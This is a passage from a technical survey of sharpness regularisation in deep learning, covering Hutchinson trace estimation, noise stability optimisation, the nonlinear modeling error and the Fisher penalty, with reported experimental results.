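Let z be a vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

zᵀHz = Σ Hii zi² + Σi≠j Hij zi zj.

Every zi² equals 1, so the first sum is the trace. Each product zi zj is +1 as often as −1, so the second sum averages to zero. The average of zᵀHz over random sign vectors is therefore the trace of H. Estimating the trace by averaging over a sample of these vectors is called Hutchinson's estimator, after a 1989 paper by Michael Hutchinson.

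Standard normal entries also give the right average, but the first sum then varies between draws too. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025), which uses the estimator to regularise another kind of network, credits Hutchinson with the result that sign vectors give the lowest variance. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the Hessian at the minimum (2, ½) has ¼ and 4 on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. A sign vector gives an estimate of 6.25 if its entries match and 2.25 if they differ. These average to the trace, 4.25. The standard deviation is 2 with sign vectors and about 6 with normal ones.

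To train with the estimator, a program draws z and treats it as a constant. One Hessian-vector product gives Hz, and the dot product of Hz with z is the estimate. One more differentiation gives the gradient of the estimate, ∇³L(z, z). The gradient of the λ1 penalty has the same form, with v1 in place of z.

Estimating the trace with random sign vectors makes its gradient noisy. In the two-weight model, the exact gradient of the trace is (2a, 2b), which is (4, 1) at (a, b) = (2, ½). A single sign vector gives either (6, 9) or (2, −7), so half of the draws push b in the wrong direction. Averaging over several vectors reduces the noise, but each extra vector adds computation.

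### Penalising the trace layer by layer

Sankar and colleagues applied the penalty to each layer separately. The Hessian of one layer's weights is a block on the diagonal of H, so the traces of the blocks add up to the trace of H. If every layer's penalty has the same coefficient, the layerwise penalty is therefore the same as the full one. Splitting it lets different processors handle different layers and stops the entries of H that link two layers from adding noise to the estimate.

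To save computation, they applied the penalty only at intervals during training. They also tried penalising only the middle half of the layers, because the Hessians of those layers had the spectra most similar to that of the full network's Hessian. The table gives test error in per cent, averaged over five runs, for small and medium-sized image classifiers.

| Network and data | No penalty | All layers | Middle layers only |
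|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| LeNet, FashionMNIST | 11.22 | 11.14 | 11.10 |
| LeNet, SVHN | 10.94 | 10.77 | |
| VGG13, SVHN | 7.73 | 7.47 | |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 18.20 | 15.11 | |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.97 | 11.95 | 11.87 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 45.25 | 44.98 | 44.81 |

The penalty lowered the error in every row, but only the gain for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 is large, at 3.09 points, which is far more than the variation between runs. Most of the other gains are about as large as that variation, and the gain for ResNet-18 is 0.02 points against a variation of about 0.2. The VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10 has no batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. Sankar and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowers the trace by itself, so a network without it may have had more to gain from the penalty. On one of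 the smaller tasks, they also checked the trace directly and found that it ended lower with the penalty, while training accuracy hardly changed.

### Estimating the trace from a few weights

Liu, Yu and Lin (2023) tested two versions of Hutchinson's estimator in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*. The full version, SEHT-H, uses sign vectors over all the weights except the bias terms. The other, SEHT-D, needs less computation and is modelled on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. At each step, SEHT-D randomly selects some layers, then some weights within them, and sets the entries of z to zero everywhere else, so it estimates only the selected weights' part of the trace.

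On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ordinary weight decay reached 94.00% test accuracy. SEHT-H with five vectors per step reached 95.59%, and SEHT-D with one vector and a selection probability of 0.01 reached 95.37%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, did about as well, at 95.39%. SEHT-D took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training when its selection probability was 0.01, and 1.3 times as long when it was 0.05. SEHT-H was much slower.

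The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where SEHT-D raised the accuracy of a wide residual network from 74.61% to 80.31%. Much of that gain was available more cheaply. Label smoothing, which only replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one, reached 79.38%. The penalty did not combine well with dropout in this experiment. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, SEHT-D lowered the test perplexity of a small recurrent language model from 95.65 to 94.86. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so lower is better.)

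Liu and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 result with the 88.13% that Sankar and colleagues reached with the same type of network. Most of the difference comes from the training set-up, since the unpenalised networks already differed by about six points. A fairer comparison is each method's gain over its own baseline, which was about 1.4 to 1.6 points for SEHT and 0.1 for the layerwise penalty.

There is also reason to doubt that the lower trace caused the improvement. SEHT-D selects layers with probability 0.01, then selects weights within them with the same probability, so a given weight enters the estimate only once in several thousand steps. Because SEHT-D and SEHT-H used the same coefficient, 0.001, the penalty in SEHT-D was on average thousands of times weaker, yet SEHT-D delivered most of the gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues report no measurements of the trace in the trained networks,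 which could have resolved this doubt.

### Weight noise as a trace penalty

An older method penalises the trace without computing any second derivatives. Before each gradient computation, it adds random noise ε to the weights, with independent normal entries of mean zero and variance σ². To second order,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ε·∇L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε.

The middle term averages to zero because ε does. In the last term, the average of εi εj is σ² if i = j and zero otherwise, so the average of εᵀHε is σ² times the trace. Minimising the loss under noise is therefore approximately the same as minimising

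L(θ) + (σ²/2)·trace(H).

In the two-weight model with squared error, the average loss under noise is exactly L + ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so the average loss has the same minima as L plus the trace penalty ½σ²(a² + b²).

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of the result for noise proportional to the size of each weight. For this noise, the average rise in loss, divided by σ², tends to half the trace of a Hessian rescaled in the same way. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) measured the rise in loss over 100 noise samples in fine-tuned networks and found that (σ²/2)·trace(H) was within 3% of it.

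Despite this, weight noise has not worked well as a regulariser. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34, a pretrained image network, on pictures of aircraft, indoor scenes and diseased retinas. Adding noise raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. Using Laplace or uniform noise instead of normal noise made little difference, as expected from the derivation, because the noise affects the second-order term only through its variance.

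Their explanation for the weak results is that the noise drowns out the penalty. Training uses one noise sample per step, and the gradient at the shifted weights is

∇L(θ + ε) ≈ ∇L(θ) + Hε + ½∇³L(ε, ε).

The last term produces the penalty and is proportional to σ². Hε averages to zero, but its size is proportional to σ, so it is far larger than the last term when σ is small. At (2, ½) in the two-weight model with σ = 0.01, the gradient of the penalty is (0.0002, 0.00005). The standard deviations of the two entries of Hε are about 0.010 and 0.041, roughly 50 and 800 times the corresponding entries of that gradient.

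### Noise stability optimisation

Zhang and colleagues remove this term with noise stability optimisation (NSO), which updates the weights with the average of the gradients at θ + ε and θ − ε. The terms Hε and −Hε cancel, which leaves ∇L(θ) + ½∇³L(ε, ε) to second order in ε. This is the gradient of the loss plus the gradient of a Hutchinson estimate of the trace penalty. With one noise sample, each step needs only two ordinary gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step and about as much as a SAM step. NSO can also average over several noise samples.

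They fine-tuned ResNet-34 on six image datasets, using the same amount of computation per step for SAM and NSO, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Data | Trace: SGD | Trace: SAM | Trace: NSO | Accuracy: SGD | Accuracy: SAM | Accuracy: NSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 | 2,429 | 1,728 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 | 9,227 | 5,244 | 82.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
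| Aircraft | 5,471 | 4,499 | 3,678 | 60.5% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,674 | 3,285 | 2,958 | 80.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Indoor scenes | 3,629 | 3,159 | 2,737 | 76.7% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| Retina | 28,607 | 15,444 | 10,970 | 62.2% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

NSO had the lowest trace on all six datasets and the highest accuracy on five. On Caltech-256, plain SGD was the most accurate although its trace was the highest. NSO's two-point lead over SAM on the retina dataset is uncertain, because the test set has only 250 images and the lead amounts to five of them.

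In an ablation with equal computation, using a pair of opposite shifts gave an average accuracy 3.6 points higher than using two independent shifts. The paired version also ended with a trace about 10.6% lower than ordinary weight noise did. Both results support the idea that cancelling Hε matters.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model from scratch to match 3.3 million images with their captions. The correct image was among the top ten results for 37.5% of captions with NSO, compared with 36.9% for SAM and 36.1% for SGD. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on a set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 39.2% with NSO, 32.7% with SAM and 27.7% with SGD. NSO also gave the lowest trace and λ1 on both tasks.

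A lower trace did not always come with higher accuracy, even within one method. When Zhang and colleagues increased SAM's perturbation radius (the distance within which it searches for a higher loss) from 0.02 to 0.05, the trace fell from 3,159 to 3,028 and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 73.8%.

They also describe a problem in which a low trace provably helps. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of random linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as WWᵀ, and many choices of W fit the measurements exactly. For these choices, the trace of the Hessian is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of the singular values of WWᵀ. Earlier work had shown that, of all the matrices that fit, the true one has the smallest such sum. In a simulation with a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, plain gradient descent overfitted.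 Both noise methods recovered the matrix more accurately, and NSO was the most accurate.

The two-weight model links flatness to size in the same way, because the trace of its Hessian, a² + b², is also the squared length of the weight vector. In problems like these, a trace penalty works by preferring small weights. Its effect on predictions depends on whether the true solution is also small in the relevant sense.

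### The two parts of the trace

The trace is the sum of two quantities with different origins. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs f with respect to its weights, the Hessian of the loss ℓ on one example is

H = Jᵀ(∂²ℓ/∂f²)J + Σ (∂ℓ/∂fk)∇²fk.

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which depends only on first derivatives of the network. The second contains the second derivatives of each output, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error and cross-entropy, this derivative of the loss is the prediction error. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, call the second term the nonlinear modeling error (NME). Researchers often drop it because it vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly.

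Away from a perfect fit, the NME can change the Hessian's eigenvalues a lot. At a = 2 and b = 1, the two-weight model outputs 2 for a target of 1, so the prediction error is 1. The Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The NME has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their sum, the Hessian, has eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85. The NME raises λ1 and creates a direction of negative curvature, but leaves the trace at 5 because its own trace is zero.

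The NME of this model has a zero trace for all a and b, since the output ab is linear in each weight on its own. In a network with hidden units, the trace of the NME depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Omae and colleagues give an explicit formula for a two-class network with one hidden layer. Each example x contributes

(1 + |x|²) δ Σ vk φ″(yk)

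to the trace of the NME, where δ is the predicted probability minus the label, yk is the input to hidden unit k, vk is that unit's output weight and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function.

The common activation function ReLU outputs max(0, y), so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at y = 0, where it is undefined. In a plain ReLU network, the NME therefore contributes nothing to the trace as software computes it, although its off-diagonal entries need not be zero. GELU, another common activation function, has a similar shape but is smooth. It multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* calculates that GELU's second derivative falls from about 0.80 at y = 0 to −0.11 at y = ±2.

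The contribution can also be negative when δ and the weighted sum of second derivatives have opposite signs. The Gauss-Newton trace is never negative for the usual losses. A penalty on the full trace can therefore favour keeping prediction errors that make the contribution negative, which a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace cannot do in this way.

### Gradient penalties and the activation function

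Dauphin and colleagues first tested the role of the NME with a different regulariser, the gradient penalty. It adds ρ|∇L| to the loss, where ρ sets the penalty's strength. In the two-weight model, |∇L| is |ab − 1|√(a² + b²), the size of the prediction error times the square root of the trace. The penalty therefore favours low curvature while errors remain, but it is zero at every minimum and so does not distinguish between them.

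The gradient of the penalty is ρHg/|g|, where g is the gradient of the loss. Each update therefore includes the Hessian-vector product Hg, and both parts of H contribute to it. At (2, 1), where g is (1, 2), the Gauss-Newton part contributes (5, 10) and the NME contributes (2, 1).

Dauphin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaging most results over five runs. Without a penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% on ImageNet. As ρ increased to 0.1, the GELU networks' accuracy rose and the ReLU networks' fell.

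They then varied the activation function gradually. The function yΦ(βy), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, is GELU when β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative becomes a spike with a height of about 0.8β and a width proportional to 1/β. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell as β increased, and at large β it was even lower than with ReLU. Accuracy stayed about the same without the penalty. Dauphin and colleagues attribute the drop to variance, since few units receive an input near zero at any moment, but those that do contribute very large second derivatives.

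In the most direct test, Dauphin and colleagues overrode the second derivatives of ReLU and GELU in software, leaving the functions' outputs and first derivatives unchanged. They replaced ReLU's second derivative with a smooth bump centred on zero and set GELU's to zero. Ordinary training uses only first derivatives, so these changes can act only through the penalty's Hessian-vector product. On ImageNet with the gradient penalty, the altered ReLU networks nearly matched unaltered GELU networks, and the altered GELU networks did as poorly as unaltered ReLU networks.

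This is strong evidence that the NME accounts for the difference between the two activation functions. It also shows that the benefit does not require the exact gradient of the penalty, because the updates with a substituted second derivative are not the gradient of any stated objective.

A ReLU network divides its weight space into regions according to which units are active on which examples. Dauphin and colleagues interpret the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian as describing how to use the current region, and the NME as carrying information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off. With ReLU, that information sits entirely at the boundaries between regions, so a derivative taken at a single point misses it.

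A finite difference between gradients can detect the change in slope at ReLU's kink. The slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the gradients on the two sides differ even though the second derivative at both points is zero. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) documents the same problem in networks trained to solve physics equations. Automatic differentiation omitted the contribution of the kinks, which made the training gradients inaccurate. Using finite differences of the loss corrected the gradients and improved the result. The loss surface was still very irregular with ReLU, but became regular when the activation function was smoothed.

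SAM also uses a finite step, and it worked with both ReLU and GELU in experiments by Dauphin and colleagues. A gradient penalty can use a finite step too. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) replaces the Hessian-vector product with the difference between two gradients, which requires only one more gradient than ordinary training and takes less time than differentiating twice.

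### Penalising only the Gauss-Newton part

In a second set of experiments, Dauphin and colleagues compared three penalties on the same networks: weight noise, the full trace of H and the Gauss-Newton trace. They estimated the full trace with Hutchinson's estimator, using one random vector per step. To estimate the Gauss-Newton trace, they drew a label from the network's own predictions and computed the squared length of the resulting gradient. The average of this squared length is the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix and, for cross-entropy, also of the Fisher matrix.

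Penalising the Gauss-Newton trace raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points. Weight noise and the full trace penalty improved it little, and the gap widened at high penalty strengths. The pattern held on both data sets and across activation functions. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that penalising the NME is harmful, although its presence in the update helps. They suggest that minimising the NME weakens the information about switching units that would otherwise guide training.

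Both halves of that conclusion can hold because the gradient of a penalty contains higher derivatives than the penalty itself. The Gauss-Newton trace depends only on first derivatives of the network, but its gradient depends on second derivatives. For a fixed drawn label, the gradient of |g|² is 2Hg, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss for that label. Averaged over labels drawn from the network's predicted distribution for an example, g is zero. The Gauss-Newton part of H is the same for every label, so its product with g also averages to zero, and only the NME part remains. If the program treats the drawn label as a constant, as in the main experiments, a penalty on the Gauss-Newton trace therefore acts entirely through the NME.

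These experiments show that the Gauss-Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy. They did not measure the curvature of the trained networks, so they do not show that the improvement came from reaching a flatter minimum than the other two penalties.

### The noise explanation and later evidence

Zhang and colleagues independently found that plain weight noise did little, but they disagree with Dauphin and colleagues about the cause. Dauphin and colleagues blame the NME, while Zhang and colleagues blame the term Hε. Zhang and colleagues obtained clear gains by cancelling that term, even though NSO still penalises the full trace, including the NME.

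The results Dauphin and colleagues got with the full trace penalty are hard to reconcile with the second explanation. This penalty differentiates zᵀHz directly, so it has no Hε term. For small noise, its average update is the same as that of NSO with a suitably chosen coefficient, yet it brought little improvement. The off-diagonal entries of H still make the estimate from a single vector noisy, but Dauphin and colleagues found no change when they used two vectors.

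Differences in the experimental settings may explain more of the disagreement. The main NSO experiments used pretrained networks. With normal noise, these fitted about 96% or more of the fine-tuning examples in the cases with published training accuracies, so prediction errors and the NME were small for most of the training. In ImageNet training from random weights, errors stay larger for longer. NSO also takes finite steps, so the kinks of ReLU affect it but not a directly differentiated trace penalty. No experiment here separates these possibilities. Comparing NSO with the Gauss-Newton penalty on ImageNet, using the same network and amount of computation, would do so.

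Liu and colleagues also penalised the full trace while training from random weights, and reported gains of more than a point on CIFAR-10. Dauphin and colleagues got a conflicting result on the same data set, though with a different network and batch size. Liu and colleagues' result is the weaker evidence because of the doubts about the strength of their penalty.

*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up and extends the split to language models. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi are among its authors, so it is not an independent replication. Singh and colleagues divided the gradient of the gradient penalty into its Gauss-Newton and NME parts and measured both during training. In image classifiers, the two parts became similar in size early on. In language models, the Gauss-Newton part dominated after the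 first few steps, and the two usually pointed in partly opposite directions.

This matters because a network can shrink its Gauss-Newton matrix just by becoming more confident. With two classes, the matrix is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, whether or not the prediction is right. Singh and colleagues therefore removed the Gauss-Newton contribution from SAM's update and kept the NME contribution. They also rescaled the shift for each weight, using the scaling from the Adam optimiser. The table shows the results for a model with 23.9 million weights.

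| Training method | Loss on new text | λ1 | Trace of H | Gauss-Newton trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with weight decay | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 | 4,745 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 | 3,231 |
| SAM with rescaled shift | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 | 3,098 |
| NME contribution only, rescaled shift | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 | 2,504 |

SAM produced the lowest λ1 and the worst loss. The method that kept only the NME contribution had the lowest trace and the best loss. It also beat Adam at 1.2 billion weights, with a loss of 2.61 compared with 2.63. Differences of this size are meaningful because repeated runs varied only in about the fourth decimal place. But both methods ran for the same number of steps, and the new method computes two gradients per step where Adam computes one, so Adam might close the gap if given the same amount of computation.

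These results conflict less than they seem to with the success of the Gauss-Newton trace penalty on ImageNet, because Dauphin and colleagues treated the sampled label as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. Greater confidence lowers the Gauss-Newton trace by changing the probabilities used to sample labels, and holding the label constant removes that effect from the gradient. On average, both methods therefore regularise through the NME alone. However, Dauphin and colleagues got similar results on images when they let an approximate gradient pass through the sampling, so the confidence effect may matter mainly for language models.

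The last two columns of the table also show that the NME adds little to the trace, about 3% for Adam and 7% for the method that kept only the NME contribution. In this model, penalties on the full trace and on the Gauss-Newton trace would have almost the same value, so any difference in their effect would have to come from their gradients or from the noise in estimating them.

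## Penalising the trace of the Fisher matrix

For the usual losses, a penalty on the trace of the Fisher matrix F acts only on the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian's trace. That part is an average of squared gradient lengths, which can be computed without second derivatives. Jastrzębski and colleagues used this fact to build a regulariser called the Fisher penalty, which they found had to act early in training. A year earlier, *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization* (Jia and Su, 2020) had proposed a similar penalty that worked best late in training.

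### The trace as a squared gradient length

F is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss for a training input x and a label ŷ drawn from the network's own predictions. The diagonal entries of ggᵀ are the squared entries of g, so the trace of ggᵀ is |g|². The trace of an average is the average of the traces, which gives

trace(F) = average of |g(x, ŷ)|² over inputs x and drawn labels ŷ.

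Estimating the trace requires only ordinary gradients, with one label sampled per input. Penalising it requires differentiating a second time, because training also needs the gradient of |g|².

Most software returns the average gradient of a batch rather than the gradient of each example. Let ḡ be the average of B gradients, each with its own drawn label. Its squared length is

|ḡ|² = (1/B²)(Σ|gi|² + Σi≠j gi·gj).

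Each gi averages to zero over its drawn label (Bartlett's first identity), and the program draws the labels independently, so each product gi·gj with i ≠ j also averages to zero. B|ḡ|² therefore equals, on average, the trace of F for the batch. *Sophia* (2023), an optimiser for language models, uses the same identity to estimate the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, notes that estimators of this kind are easier to implement. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for a batch split into several parts.

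The argument fails when the gradients are computed with the true training labels. These gradients share a common direction that lowers the training loss, so the products gi·gj do not cancel. The gradients also vanish when the model fits the data perfectly. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), the empirical Fisher of a classifier that has memorised its training data falls to the limit of numerical precision while F is still measurable. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the empirical Fisher and F can also differ a lot early in training.

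### How the Fisher penalty works

Jastrzębski and colleagues add α|ḡ|² to the loss, where α sets the penalty's strength. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one label for each example in the batch from the network's predicted probabilities.
2. Average the gradients for these labels and compute the squared length of the average.
3. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights and multiply by α.
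4. Add this to the ordinary loss gradient for ten training steps, then start again with new labels.

They presented the batch average as an approximation and supported it with measurements, in which |ḡ|² and the trace of F correlated very strongly for most of training, though not in the final phase. Bartlett's identity explains the correlation. It may have broken down late in training because the estimate was noisy. When a network is confident, a label sampled from its predictions is almost always the most likely one, whose gradient is close to zero, so a few rare samples dominate the estimate.

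The identity also implies that α has to be about B times as large with the batch average as with single examples. This fits the ranges they searched, which were 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² for a version that squares the gradient of one example and 10⁻² to 1 for the average over a batch of 128. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached almost the same best test accuracy with the two versions, 79.7% and 80.0%.

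Recomputing the penalty's gradient at every step instead of every tenth step didn't change accuracy on this network either, but they caution that very large learning rates or larger models might need more frequent updates. At the same learning rate, training took 9% to 69% longer per epoch with the penalty than without it. These timings are rough, because changing only the learning rate, which doesn't affect the amount of computation, changed the time per epoch by half in one case.

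### Catastrophic Fisher explosion

A small learning rate allows λ1 to rise further before gradient descent becomes unstable. Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar effect on the trace of F under SGD. They trained a wide residual network on TinyImageNet at learning rates of 0.0316, the best in a grid search, and 0.001. At the lower rate, the trace rose sharply early in training and the network overfitted badly. They named this pattern catastrophic Fisher explosion.

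Across learning rates on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, runs with a larger trace in the first two to seven epochs had lower final test accuracy. Varying the batch size on the two CIFAR data sets gave the same pattern. Occasional measurements could have missed an equally high but brief peak in the runs with a large learning rate, so the trace was also measured at every step for a small network on CIFAR-10. With a large learning rate, it never came close to the peak of the low-rate run.

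The learning rate affects much besides the trace, so this correlation does not show that the trace matters. To test this more directly, they kept the learning rate 10 to 30 times too small and added the penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy was 52.57% on TinyImageNet, 36.86% for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 and 71.32% for the small network on CIFAR-10.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last four columns use the small learning rate. The true-label penalty is like the Fisher penalty but takes labels from the training set, and the random-label penalty draws them uniformly from all classes. The input penalty uses the gradient with respect to the image instead of the weights.

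| Network and data | Tuned rate, no penalty | Fisher penalty | True-label penalty | Random-label penalty | Input penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 56.73 | 56.44 | 55.41 | 52.79 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09 | 66.41 | 64.42 | 66.39 | 62.12 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 49.87 | 47.35 | 48.26 | 45.26 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96 | 57.05 | 57.68 | 58.15 | 58.68 |
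| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 79.66 | 75.73 | 79.76 | 75.68 |

The Fisher penalty more than made up for the small learning rate in every row. However, only the TinyImageNet runs used data augmentation, so the other networks had a lot to gain from any regulariser. The random-label penalty also did better than the Fisher penalty in two rows and almost as well for DenseNet.

The height of the early peak does not fully explain the accuracies. For DenseNet, the trace peaked at about 98 with the small learning rate and no penalty, 66 with the Fisher penalty and 25 with the tuned rate, yet the Fisher penalty and the tuned rate gave almost the same accuracy. The true-label penalty gave a slightly lower peak than the Fisher penalty, 64, but its accuracy was two points lower.

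Large batches had a similar effect to small learning rates. A batch ten times as large lowered the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.94% to 73.7%. With the Fisher penalty and half the learning rate, accuracy rose to 78.7%, while halving the learning rate alone gave 73.59%.

In a second set of experiments, Jastrzębski and colleagues added the penalty to training with the tuned learning rate and standard data augmentation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

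| Network and data | Test, no penalty | Test, Fisher penalty | Training, no penalty | Training, Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.70 | 60.00 | 99.86 | 93.65 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.82 | 65.08 | 98.64 | 93.06 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.48 | 71.53 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 87.16 | 87.52 | 97.52 | 98.94 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.41 | 74.19 | 98.75 | 97.53 |

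DenseNet did not improve, and the small network's gain is within the variation between runs. The two large gains, of more than five points each, came with the largest falls in training accuracy. The penalty kept those networks from fitting part of the training data, so the results do not show that the flatter of two equally good fits generalises better. The wide residual network on CIFAR-100 is closer to a test of that claim, because its training accuracy was equal with and without the penalty. It gained about two points, but its penalised result varied by 1.2 points between runs. The TinyImageNet gain may also be slightly inflated, because α was chosen without a separate validation set.

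### Noisy labels and memorisation

Jastrzębski and colleagues think the penalty helps at least partly because it reduces memorisation. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise mislabelled or unusual examples. To test whether the penalty slows memorisation, they replaced the labels of 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 training examples with random ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

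| Noisy labels | Network | No penalty | Fisher penalty | Random-label penalty | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.74 | 60.18 | 58.46 | 52.31 |
| 25% | ResNet-52 | 53.30 | 58.31 | 57.60 | 61.61 |
| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.05 | 51.33 | 50.33 | 39.15 |
| 50% | ResNet-52 | 43.35 | 47.99 | 50.08 | 51.71 |

The gains are 18 and 21 points for VGG-11, far larger than any gain with clean labels. They are about five points for ResNet-52, where mixup did better.

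Their explanation is that the penalty slows the learning of randomly labelled examples more than that of clean ones. A gradient step on one example lowers its loss by about η|g|², so the network learns examples with large gradients faster. Suppose an example has a uniformly random label and the network still gives every class the same probability. The label then has the same distribution as one drawn from the network's predictions, so the average of |g|² over the random label equals the example's contribution to the trace of F. Shrinking the trace therefore slows the learning of that example. The network learns clean examples earlier and predicts them more confidently, so they contribute less to the trace.

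The last layer of a classifier shows how large this difference can be. If the network predicts probabilities pc for an example and φ is the vector of inputs to the last layer, the example contributes

(1 − Σpc²)|φ|²

to the trace of that layer's Fisher matrix. With 100 classes, the first factor is 0.99 when all the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99. If φ has the same length in both cases, the uncertain example contributes about 50 times as much as the confident one.

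The formula does not depend on whether an example's label is correct. Correctly labelled but unusual examples can also leave the network uncertain, so the penalty slows learning on them too. In the VGG-11 runs with 25% noise, final training accuracy on the clean examples was 99.79% without the penalty and 79.52% with it. But when Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks at the same accuracy on clean examples, the penalised ones had memorised fewer noisy examples. The penalty also brought the gradient lengths of noisy and clean examples closer together.

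The random-label penalty fits the same explanation, because the network's predictions are close to uniform early in training, which makes the two penalties nearly equal. The explanation also implies that the penalty has little effect on examples the network has already memorised, because an example contributes little to the trace once the network is confident in its label, even if that label is wrong.

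Later studies examined how memorisation appears in the spectrum. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels until it classified every training image correctly. They then kept only the part of the first layer's weights along the top 45 or so eigenvectors of that layer's Fisher matrix. Accuracy on real images stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In this layer, the information needed to classify the noise images lay mostly in directions with small eigenvalues, but the last layer showed no such separation.

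This result complicates the link between sharpness and memorisation, because the sharpest directions in that layer held what the network had learned about real images. It may be a reason to penalise the trace rather than λ1, since the trace gives the many small eigenvalues the same weight as the largest. But Bernstein and colleagues edited trained networks and did not train any with a penalty.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained networks with corrupted labels and measured the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. It rose while the networks memorised the corrupted labels and fell once they had fitted them. In one series of runs, the peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong. These gradients use the training labels, so the underlying matrix is a version of the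 empirical Fisher with the mean gradient subtracted. Effective rank measures how evenly the gradients spread, whereas the Fisher penalty reduces the trace. The results still suggest that memorisation happens in a distinct stage of training, so a penalty against it would have to act before or during that stage.

### From the log-determinant to the trace

Jia and Su ranked minima by the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher matrix at each minimum, which is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, and then derived a penalty from this metric. A lower value should mean better generalisation, and they support this with a theoretical bound.

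The determinant of the Fisher matrix is zero if any eigenvalue is zero, which is unavoidable when a network has many more weights than training examples. The log-determinant is therefore estimated from a smaller matrix, which contains the dot products between the gradients of 100 training examples. The eigenvalues of this 100 × 100 matrix are proportional to the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for those examples. The estimate is the average log-determinant of the smaller matrix over 100 draws of examples. The gradients use the training labels, so in practice this measures the empirical Fisher.

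They tested the metric on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting. Each comparison varied the number of randomly labelled training images, the kind of data augmentation or the batch size. The metric rose with test error in all three comparisons. The largest eigenvalue and the sum of squared eigenvalues rose with test error when the number of random labels or the batch size varied, but not when the data augmentation did.

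Penalising the log-determinant directly would be impractical. It would require eigenvalues and second derivatives at every step, and its strong push on the smallest eigenvalues could drive them to zero. Jia and Su replace it with the trace. For n eigenvalues, the geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean:

(λ1λ2…λn)^(1/n) ≤ (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)/n.

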